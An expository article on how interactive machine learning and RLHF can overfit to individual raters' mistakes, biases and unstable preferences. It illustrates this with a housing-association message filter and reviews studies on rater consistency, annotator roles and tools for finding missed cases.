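# Overfitting to individual users in interactive machine learning

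## Interactive training and the people who supply its data

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by repeatedly giving input, seeing the updated model and responding to it. The person may be a musician teaching a computer to recognise her gestures, or an office worker sorting messages. The training procedure usually treats the user's input as correct. If the user is mistaken about part of the task or has unusual tastes, the model can overfit to that user, which means it learns the mistake or the taste along with the task and then serves that user better than it serves others.

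### One cycle of training

A clerk at a housing association who receives several hundred messages a week from tenants might want a filter that separates the urgent ones from those that can wait. She marks twenty messages by hand, and the system fits a first model to those twenty and applies it to the rest of the inbox. In the results, she finds a report of a gas smell under "can wait" and moves it to "urgent". The system adds the corrected message to its training data, refits the model within seconds and sorts the inbox again. In every round, she responds to the model's output and the model updates, so her next response depends on what the last update showed her.

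With a fixed dataset, these activities are separate. Somebody collects and labels the messages in advance. A specialist chooses the algorithm and the features, which are the measurable properties of a message, such as its words, that the model uses to make its prediction. The clerk may not see the filter until it is finished. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project of this older kind, in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. The biochemists would object at a meeting that two proteins did not belong together, and the practitioners would adjust the parameters and bring new groups to the next meeting. Interactive updates, by contrast, are rapid, small and focused on one aspect of the model, so a user with no training in machine learning can steer the model by trial and error.

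Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) with bringing the term into research on human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen had built Crayons, a tool that let interface designers make image classifiers by painting. To make a hand tracker, a designer painted a few strokes of "skin" and "background" over a photograph, looked at how the system classified the remaining pixels, and painted over its mistakes. According to their companion paper of the same year, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, this loop requires training each new classifier in one to three seconds on around 100,000 painted pixels. To reach that speed, they accepted a weaker learning algorithm because they expected designers to correct its errors.

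Five briefly trained users tested the tool, working on each classifier until it agreed with 98 per cent of the researchers' hand-made pixel labels. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. The labels covered the training images, so the trial measured how fast people could teach the system but did not test how well the classifiers worked on new images.

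The omission fits Fails and Olsen's aim. They thought the classifier had to reflect the designer's intent as her examples expressed it, but did not have to predict that intent in new situations, because a designer who met an error could correct it at once. This is reasonable while the designer is using the tool, but much less so after she has exported the classifier to people who cannot correct it. For example, a designer who paints only photographs of her own hand may well produce a tracker that works only for her hand. Fails and Olsen saw part of this difficulty, and advised anyone building a skin tracker to collect images with a variety of skin colours.

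In some systems the model also affects which cases the person judges. *ICE* (2014) presents a tool with which non-experts build classifiers for rare categories. After a short start-up period, the tool picks the items for the user to label next. It favours items that the current model is likely to get wrong and skips the many that the model estimates have almost no chance of belonging to the category. This practice, called active learning, saves labour, but it also means that the user's early answers influence which items they see later.

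### What people put in

Correcting a label is only one way to give a model input. The clerk could use all of the following ways to teach her filter and a second model that drafts replies to tenants.

| Form of input | What the clerk does | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks a message "urgent" | As the right answer for that message |
| Chosen example | Looks for a message about a gas leak and adds it to the training data | As a fair specimen of its category |
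| Feature | Tells the filter to give more weight to the word "leak" | As a fact about which words bear on urgency |
| Praise or blame | Clicks a thumbs-up after the filter forwards a message to the repair team | As the value of what the system has just done |
| Demonstration | Forwards ten messages herself while the system records her choices | As the way to act in such situations |
| Preference comparison | Picks the better of two draft replies | As evidence that the chosen draft has the higher quality |

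The last column is where the system can treat a personal habit as a fact about the task. Even if "leak" matters to the clerk only because her office once flooded, the filter will give the word more weight for everybody.

People often want to offer more than labels. In a study reviewed by Amershi and colleagues, Stumpf and colleagues showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier and invited them to correct its mistakes however they liked. The participants produced about 500 pieces of feedback, many of which proposed new features or changed the importance of existing ones. In another study from the same review, Kulesza and colleagues let users ask a text classifier why it had filed a message under one heading and not another. The system might show a bar graph in which the word "job" counted more strongly toward news than toward résumés, and the user could drag the bars to where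 she thought they belonged. Most participants significantly improved their classifiers, although all of them had difficulties, such as choosing which of several thousand words to adjust.

Definitions of interactive machine learning differ on how deliberate the input has to be. Amershi and colleagues count film and music recommenders, whose users like or dislike single items, among the most familiar examples. Knox, in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of university course slides, requires that the person give input intentionally and in the role of a teacher. The difference matters for overfitting because a viewer who clicks "dislike" is giving her own opinion and has no reason to ask whether other viewers would agree, while a teacher might ask if she knew that others were going to use the model.

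### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adapting large language models to what people want, usually uses preference comparisons as its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method's usual form in three steps, which the association's reply-drafting model can illustrate.

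The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Staff write good replies to a sample of messages, and developers train an existing language model to imitate the replies. Good replies are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness, there is rarely one correct reply. People find it much easier to say which of two drafts is better.

Reward modelling, the second step, makes use of that ease. The language model produces two drafts in reply to the same message, and a rater (a person whose labels, scores or comparisons serve as training data) chooses between them. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any draft a numerical score in the rater's place.

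In the third step, the developers optimise the policy, the rule by which the language model chooses its output. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its drafts earn higher scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy optimised only for its scores could exploit its flaws. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model of the first step. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

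The link between a rater's choices and the reward model's scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts. Suppose draft A scores 2.0 and draft B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the formula gives 1/1.22, or about 0.82. A rater should therefore choose A roughly 82 times in 100. Equal scores give exactly one half. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which draft is better and by how much, but not how good either one is in itself. In training, developers start from the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters pick drafts like A over drafts like B 82 times in 100, the fitted scores will settle about 1.5 apart.

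The formula does not identify the rater. Occasional lapses of attention do little harm, because the formula allows for some choices that go against the scores. But if the clerk always prefers the curter draft, training raises the scores of curt drafts just as it would if curtness made them better.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of several language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. The recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it. Many comparisons together may make this clear, provided that the raters do not share a preference for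 length or caution.

RLHF is a less direct version of the clerk's cycle. A rater seldom sees how her choice changed the model, and during optimisation the policy may produce many drafts that no human reads, because the reward model scores them.

### Ground truth, test sets and two kinds of overfitting

Ground truth means the answers that a training procedure treats as correct, whether or not they are. Textbooks tend not to mention that these answers may be wrong. The glossary in *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* describes ground truth as the known correct output for some of the data, which may come from human labelling, sensors or simulation. Sensors can measure whether a wall is wet but not whether a message is urgent, so the ground truth for the clerk's filter is her own judgements.

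Developers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the development set to choose between versions of the model (for example, to decide how many words the filter should take into account), and keep the test set aside until the end to estimate how the model will do on new cases. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) explain in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* that separate data are needed because accuracy on the training set is too favourable to a model that has "overfit" to it. Where data are scarce, developers can use cross-validation, which repeats the split several times so that every example serves once as a test case, and then averages the results. Both procedures assume that future cases will be more or less like the ones already collected.

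The familiar kind of overfitting, to the data, means learning chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur in new cases. Suppose a pipe burst in Hartley Street during the week when the clerk labelled her first messages. The filter may learn to treat the words "Hartley Street" as a sign of urgency. This rule fails on messages from other weeks, so a test set drawn from those weeks will reveal the error, and more training data will usually correct it.

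A model overfits to the user when it learns a trainer's own consistent departures from the target and so fails for the target population, the people or cases it ought to serve. Suppose the association now classes reports of damp as urgent, but the clerk learned her job under older rules and files them under "can wait". The association plans to install her filter in all its offices. She sets aside 100 messages as a test set and labels them herself, and the filter agrees with her on 96. A colleague who knows the current rules then labels the same messages and differs from her only on the twelve that concern damp, all of which the filter has put under "can wait". Measured against the colleague's labels, the filter gets all twelve damp messages wrong in addition to its original four errors, so its score drops from 96 to 84.

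More labels from the clerk would not help. A filter that copied her perfectly would score 100 on her test and 88 on her colleague's. (For a filter that nobody but the clerk would ever use, a close copy of her habits might be just what she wanted.)

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) notes that overfitting "seems little discussed" in work on interactive machine learning, and describes another way it can arise, through feedback from users who have already seen the training data. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled posts while a model suggested labels, and the interactively trained models adapted to each student's annotations. Such adaptation is a precondition for overfitting to the user, but is not itself overfitting. One student accepted fewer suggestions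 as the model adapted more, and the study leaves open whether the suggestions amplify bias.

Fiebrink and colleagues studied a professional cellist who trained classifiers to recognise her bow movements. She rated every version of every classifier from 1 to 10 after trying it out, and the researchers later compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy. On four of the six tasks with enough versions to compare, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74; on the other two it was 0.65 and 0.93. In an early training set for horizontal bow position, she had mislabelled every example of one class. The wrong labels were easy to learn, so cross-validation gave a good result for a model that was useless to her. On the other three tasks with negative correlations, the researchers think it likely that she had varied something else together with the movement, such as the string she was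 playing, and that the model had learned that instead. The exact coefficients deserve little weight because the study had one musician and only a few versions on some tasks. Still, the mechanism is clear. Test cases taken from the trainer's own data have the same fault as the training cases, so cross-validation does not reveal it.

The cellist found the problems by playing, then built classifiers that she rated 10 on all four tasks. She could do this because she knew the right answer and had only failed to convey it. But when the clerk tests her filter and sees a report of damp under "can wait", she doesn't notice a mistake, because the filter has done what she thinks it should.

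## How a person's judgement becomes the training target

The training procedure cannot correct the clerk's mistake about damp either, since her labels are its only information about which messages are urgent.

### What a training loss measures

A training loss is a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels, and training adjusts the model to make that number small. Suppose the clerk now scores messages for urgency from 0 to 10 instead of sorting them into two piles, and the loss is the squared difference between her score and the model's. For messages of one kind, it works out as follows:

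average loss = variance of her scores + (her average score − the model's score)²

Under the association's current rules, a report of damp should score 7. The clerk's scores for such reports average 3, with a variance of 1. Measured against those scores, a model that gives the reports a 3 has an average squared error of 1, while one that gives them the correct 7 has an average squared error of 1 + 4² = 17. Training therefore moves the model towards 3.

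The formula does not include the correct score. If the rules were different and damp deserved a 3, an accurate clerk could produce the same scores, and every model would have the same loss. Because both situations yield the same data, no change to the training procedure can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the association needs other information, such as the text of the rules, a colleague's scores or a record of which reports led to emergency repairs.

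The usual loss for preference comparisons has the same property. It is lowest when the reward model's predicted probabilities match the shares of raters who chose each draft, whatever their reasons.

### Target, bias and noise

It helps to write a judgement as a sum of four parts:

judgement = target + shared bias + individual bias + noise

The target is the score the message ought to get. Shared bias is a consistent departure from the target across a whole group. For example, everyone in the clerk's office might score damp too low because they trained under the old rules. Individual bias is one person's consistent departure, such as when the clerk habitually scores leaks higher than her colleagues do because her office once flooded. Noise varies at random between judgements, as when she misreads a line.

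Suppose that the variances of these parts, meaning their average squared sizes, are 0.25 for shared bias, 0.5 for individual bias and 1 for noise, and that the parts are independent of one another. If n people from one group each score a message m times, the average of all their scores has this expected squared error:

error = 0.25 + 0.5/n + 1/(n × m)

| Scores | Shared bias | Individual bias | Noise | Total error |
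|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from one person | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 100 from one person | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Ten each from ten people | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| One each from 100 people | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.265 |
| Any number of people from the group | 0.25 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | never below 0.25 |

Asking one person 100 times removes nearly all the noise but none of her individual bias. Asking 100 people once each takes the same number of scores and cuts the error from 0.76 to 0.265. Adding more people from the same group then reduces the error almost no further, and only raters with different shared biases could bring it below 0.25. The calculation assumes that each repeated score is a fresh judgement. A person who remembers her earlier answer may give it again, and repetition would then remove less noise than the table shows.

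Agreement among raters does not reveal shared bias. Subtracting one colleague's score from another's cancels both the target and the shared bias, leaving only individual bias and noise. For example, if everyone in an office learned the old rules, their scores for damp can agree closely and still be wrong.

Noise is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which the model had written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of cases. The rate was 73.9 per cent for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better"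 and 58.6 per cent for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons.

A rate of 68 per cent is compatible with a fairly strong preference, though it may look close to chance. A rater who picks draft A with probability 0.8 each time will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 between the drafts' scores. The same rate could also come from a mix of people with firm preferences and people with none, who chose an answer because the task required one.

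### Whether a response expresses a preference

In *Position* (ICML 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Later psychologists found that people often form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations are prominent. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

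Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and illustrate them with cases from PRISM. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people contributed to it, and the researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. In each case below, one person gave the same response different scores out of 100.

| Type | What happens | Case from PRISM | Proposed treatment |
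|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers to complete the task | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot and may weigh things differently next time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
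| Measurement artifact | The score comes from inattention, confusion or a faulty task | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The four-part sum assumes that a judgement has a target. If the target is the rater's own preference and she has none, her scores contain no information about it, however many she gives. A constructed preference, which she forms when asked, contains some information but also depends on the wording of the question. If the wording affects all raters in the same way, it acts as a shared bias.

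To find unstable responses in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs in which one person had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs, but only 65 had the same prompt and the same reply. In the others, the person may have had good reason to score the two replies differently. When the researchers required that the same language model had written both replies, 44 pairs remained. They classified these by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

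These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers examined only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They could not imagine one for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

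Two of the prompt pairs show the difference between noise and shared bias. In one pair, both prompts were requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app. About 22 per cent of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences almost cancelled out. In the other pair, both prompts were requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share, 24 per cent, gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over 91 people left a gap of 15 points because the wording shifted many of their scores in the same direction. The gap may not be an error, however, because only one researcher judged the prompts equivalent, and a careful reader could find the higher-rated one more dangerous since it mentions ignoring alarms.

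### What a filter for consistency removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that discarding inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The less consistent raters were also more permissive, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness instead of averaging out as ordinary noise would.

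This conclusion depends on how inconsistency was measured. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so there were no repeated ratings to compare. Instead, the measure groups prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. It divides the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

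However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues built their set to range from benign to clearly harmful. For example, two people might rate the same five prompts on one theme, arranged from least to most harmful. Rater A gives them 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90, with a variance of 10. Rater B gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If random selections from either person's ratings have a variance of 800, A's ratio is about 0.01 and B's is 1. By this measure, B has no stable view of the theme, even though B ranked all five prompts correctly by harm.

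The example suggests another explanation for the link with permissiveness. A person who rates everything on a theme as harmful will have a lower ratio and a higher mean harm rating than a person who makes distinctions. This could explain at least part of the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating.

The two headline figures also need correcting. The 13-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, discarding the less consistent half moves the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

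The paper's appendix describes a simulation of flipped verdicts using random panels of five raters. Panels from the more consistent half of the pool reached a different verdict from whole-pool panels on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7 per cent, which is close to the published figure, but the 11 flips show the effect of discarding the *consistent* raters. Li and colleagues also chose to include many borderline prompts, where a small shift in opinion can change the verdict, so a more ordinary set would probably show fewer flips.

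Such a filter does not seem to single out any obvious social group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency. But a filter can remove an opinion without removing a demographic group. Given the correlation of −0.65, discarding raters with high ratios mostly means discarding permissive raters.

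Some differences in harm ratings clearly come from something other than carelessness. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. The pattern is systematic, although the traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the model included combinations of traits, partly because most of the variation lies between prompts. Filtering out the permissive raters in PluriHarms improves the data if they answered carelessly, but makes the ratings stricter than the population's if they had considered the matter and thought fewer requests harmful. Without repeated ratings, there is no good way to tell which happened.

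For new datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the better method of repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items after an interval, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves the reward model.

Even a good consistency test would not detect the clerk's bias. She would pass because she gives damp a low score every time, while a colleague who knows the rules but sometimes misreads a message might fail. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater's answers are perfectly repeatable, but they don't measure what the developers intended. Filtering for consistency reduces noise, but consistently biased ratings may then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

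### Shifts in a rater's state

Some departures from the target may be temporary but last longer than a moment's inattention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for shifts in a rater's state (her emotions, attention and self-regulation while she works). They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

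A lasting shift in raters' states in one direction biases the dataset however large it grows, whereas the effect of independent variation around a neutral point would shrink as data were added. Suppose that strained raters make 20 per cent of the comparisons, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the more comforting reply by 0.15. The overall probability then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 0.50 to 0.53, however many raters work under the same conditions. A reward model that fits the new probability exactly will raise the comforting reply's score by about 0.12 relative to the other reply, and policy training may enlarge the effect.

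Shared working conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. These raters give an estimate about as precise as 48 independent raters would. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure precisely but does not change its size. The numbers are illustrative, since no one has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

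The most direct test would follow individual raters over time and check whether their choices drift as they read more distressing material. Only the companies that hold the records could do this, so the proposed audit examines finished models instead:

1. The auditor assembles 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal.
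2. Each model answers every prompt at least five times.
3. Software measures features of the answers, such as how early the first validating sentence comes and how many sentences validate the user's feelings compared with how many direct her towards advice or help.
4. The auditor compares the results across models and types of prompt.

If the hypothesis is right, responses should be strongly comforting on prompts about distress and close to normal on neutral ones. The authors assume that training towards general friendliness would instead raise warmth by a similar amount on all prompts.

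Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results, so the audit remains untested. They plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available language model, to test whether their measures are reliable and can detect differences between stages of training. They say the pilot could not show that rater state caused any such difference. It could hardly do so with this model, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training. Evidence for the first step of the hypothesis is also indirect, because most of what is publicly known about strain in this kind of work concerns content moderators rather than people who compare model outputs.

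Their warning about ordinary evaluation applies regardless of the pilot's results. If the same strained raters also made the comparisons that developers keep for testing, a reward model that has learned the effect of strain will predict those comparisons well, just as the clerk's filter did well on her own test.

### Three roles and three standards of error

So far, the target has been a score that somebody could look up in the association's rules. In many tasks it is less clear what a rater's answer should match. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the rater's role is extension, evidence or authority. The dispute over damp shows how each role changes what counts as a mistake.

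Under the extension model, a rater should answer as the designers would. The association's managers have no time to read every message, so the clerk applies their rules for them. Her error is the difference between her label and the one they would have given, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally rejected prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

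Under the evidence model, a rater's judgement is information about something that does not depend on the designers. It may concern a fact, such as whether damp in a particular flat is likely to make the tenant ill. In that case the managers can be as wrong as the clerk, and a doctor's opinion should count for more than either of theirs. The judgement may also concern what a community thinks. If 30 per cent of tenants consider damp urgent, a dataset in which 30 per cent of raters say so is accurate, and the minority's answers are not mistakes. Error here is the difference between the distribution of opinion in the data and the distribution among tenants.

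Under the authority model, raters have the right to decide. The association might choose a panel of tenants at random and agree to treat damp as the panel directs. If the panel interprets "urgent" reasonably, there is no answer key by which its judgements could be proved wrong. Errors can occur only in the procedure, for instance if the panel does not represent the tenants or if managers replace members whose answers they dislike.

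In the earlier numerical example, the error depends on the role given to the judgements, even if the labels stay the same. One score from each of 100 people had an expected squared error of 0.265 when measured against an outside fact, and 0.25 of that came from their shared bias. If the target is instead the group's own average opinion, the shared bias is part of the target, so the error falls to 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015.

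The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Comparing their answers with a key written by the designers suits the extension model. Checking whether raters agree with each other is reasonable under that model, or when they are giving evidence about a fact, although shared bias can still mislead. Neither check suits a survey of community opinion or a panel with authority, because disagreement is expected in both. The same objection applies to the consistency filter in PluriHarms, because discarding the permissive raters would amount to removing votes if those 100 people were serving as representatives.

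Coyne argues that developers cannot combine extension with authority, because choosing raters who agree with the designers destroys the independence that gives a panel its authority. Yet instructions to raters often don't specify which role they should take. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whose understanding of those words they should use. One rater may apply what she takes to be company policy while another follows her own conscience, and their labels enter the same dataset as if both had answered the same question. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters in such projects often agree so little.

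Coyne's remedy is to collect judgements on different qualities separately and choose a role for each. Designers could decide on a model's tone and treat raters as an extension of themselves. They would assess the accuracy of medication advice using evidence from people who know the facts, and offensiveness using evidence of what the community thinks. A representative panel would decide whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. Somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open which of the three roles should apply to that decision.

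## What users leave out or cannot see

The clerk's error about damp comes from a rule she believes, so showing her more reports of damp will not change her labels. Other errors come from missing information. Suppose none of her training messages mentions a carbon monoxide alarm. She would correctly mark such a message as urgent if she saw one, but her filter has no example to learn from. Showing her one to label solves the problem.

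### Cases that never come to mind

People who choose their own training examples choose from the cases that occur to them. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for finding the cases they miss, and distinguishes two kinds of error it might reveal. In an ignorance error, the model has the features it needs but has not been trained on a suitable example, so adding one to the training set corrects the error. In a feature blindness error, the model lacks a feature it needs. If the clerk's filter checks only for the words "leak", "gas" and "fire", it cannot distinguish a message about a beeping alarm from any other message without those words, so labelling the message does not help.

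Uncertainty sampling, the most common form of active learning, is poorly suited to finding feature blindness. It selects the items whose scores are closest to the boundary between the categories for the user to label. A filter with no feature for alarms may score the alarm message far from the boundary, in which case uncertainty sampling does not select it.

AnchorViz relies on the user's own ideas about neighbouring concepts. It displays items as points inside a ring, on which the user places "anchors" representing concepts she defines with examples or keywords. Each item is drawn towards the anchors in proportion to its similarity to them, and its colour shows the model's current prediction. In one of Suh and colleagues' scenarios, a food blogger training a recipe classifier makes an anchor from restaurant menus, which he does not count as recipes. Among the pages that move towards it,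 he notices some that the model has classed as recipes. They turn out to be advertisements for catering, a category he had not thought of, and he can now label them and add a feature for catering.

To test the tool, Suh and colleagues built a classifier for web pages about cooking and then damaged it by deleting 25 of its 37 features, reducing each of the others to a single word or phrase, and removing the training items it misclassified. The damaged classifier scored 100 per cent on its training set and 75.8 per cent on a test set. Sixteen employees of a large software company then spent about 20 minutes each looking for its mistakes among some 3,700 unlabelled pages.

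All but one of them found feature blindness errors at a higher rate than any automatic method. The classifier was wrong about 47.8 per cent of the pages that uncertainty sampling selected, compared with 25.5 per cent of all the unlabelled pages. However, only 8.7 per cent of the selected pages were feature blindness errors. These errors made up 24.0 per cent of the whole pool, so random selection would have found them at a higher rate.

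The effect on test accuracy was less clear. The researchers restored the 37 features, added the examples each participant had found to the training set and retrained the classifier. Every participant's version beat the one from uncertainty sampling, but only three beat the versions from random sampling. Suh and colleagues explain that the pool contained many high-confidence errors, which random sampling could easily find. They add that finding a rare concept, such as recipes for insects, cannot raise the score if the test set contains no example of it.

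The participants had an advantage over the clerk because they had not built the classifier. Its gaps came from the researchers' deletions, so a newcomer has no particular reason to share them. The clerk would be looking for gaps that come from her own experience.

In a second study, 14 other employees built classifiers from scratch for newsgroup posts about cars and gun politics. Each used AnchorViz for one topic and a combination of uncertainty sampling and keyword search for the other. Whenever a participant gave a wrong label, the system showed the right one and asked for a correction, so mistaken beliefs about the categories could not affect the training labels. For cars, participants gave an average of 25 labels with AnchorViz and 36 with the other interface, and test accuracy was 0.79 with both. For gun politics, the averages were 27 and 48 labels, with accuracies of 0.69 and 0.68.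 The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because the sample was small.

In the recordings of these sessions, participants nearly always got the idea for a new feature from a post they were reading. Only one recalled a concept without such a prompt, although participants had rated themselves familiar with both topics. This suggests that the clerk, if asked to list every kind of urgent message, would leave out some that she would recognise at once. One participant also wanted help escaping a state "where everything seems to be working right". A model that misses some cases looks this way to a user who hasn't thought of those cases either.

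Other people can supply some of the missing cases. Suh and colleagues report that Attenberg and colleagues asked crowd workers to find items that a model would get wrong. The workers found more errors that the model made with high confidence than a random sampler that drew from every range of the model's scores. The association could give the same task to staff in its other offices, who receive messages that the clerk's office never gets.

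### Concepts that change during labelling

New cases can also change what a user means by a category. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Suppose the clerk marks 12 messages about broken boilers as "can wait". Then a tenant with a newborn baby writes that her flat has no heating, and the clerk decides that broken boilers are urgent. She marks this message and the next seven about boilers as urgent. If the filter cannot distinguish between boiler messages, it will learn to mark them all as "can wait", even though she has changed her mind, because the 12 old labels outnumber the eight new ones.

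The researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, to find out how common such changes are. Amershi's (2016) slides, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, give an average consistency of 81.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which means the average expert changed about 37 of the 200 labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, also report inconsistent responses about 25 per cent of the time across four language-processing tasks.

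Some of the 37 changes were presumably noise, but noise should move labels in both directions about equally. The researchers checked for an imbalance with a chi-square test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes from "yes" to "no" with the number from "no" to "yes". If 25 of 37 changes went one way and 12 the other, for example, the statistic would be (25 − 12)²/37, or about 4.6, above the usual threshold of 3.84. Six of the nine experts had a significant imbalance, so their idea of the category had probably become broader or narrower. The test cannot show when this happened. An expert might have changed her mind during the first session, or forgotten her original criteria in the following weeks.

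Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling as a remedy. In the slides' example, a person decides which pages are about cats. With ordinary labelling, she puts each page under "cat" or "not cat". With structured labelling, she can also create named groups within each category, such as "lions" or "cat poster". If she later decides that lions should not count as cats, she moves the whole group. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages to help her decide.

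People who used structured labelling revised their labels significantly more, labelled more consistently and preferred it to the ordinary method. Of these results, consistency matters most for training, since people might revise more simply because the tool makes it easy. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues similarly found, in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010), that users readily took to revising their input when they could examine several possible models during training.

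Grouping examples saves work because a teacher who changes her mind does not have to relabel them one by one. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of a classifier for gardening pages, whose teacher may be unsure whether botanical gardens belong. If she has labelled them as a separate sub-concept from the start, she can include or exclude them all in one step. The sub-concept labels do not help the learning algorithm, but they record her decision in a form that other people can read.

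That record could help with the clerk's error about damp. Structured labelling would not lead her to notice it, because she would just have a group called "damp" under "can wait". But a colleague who looked through her groups would see the mistake immediately and could correct the whole group, whereas the same rule is hard to spot among hundreds of separate labels.

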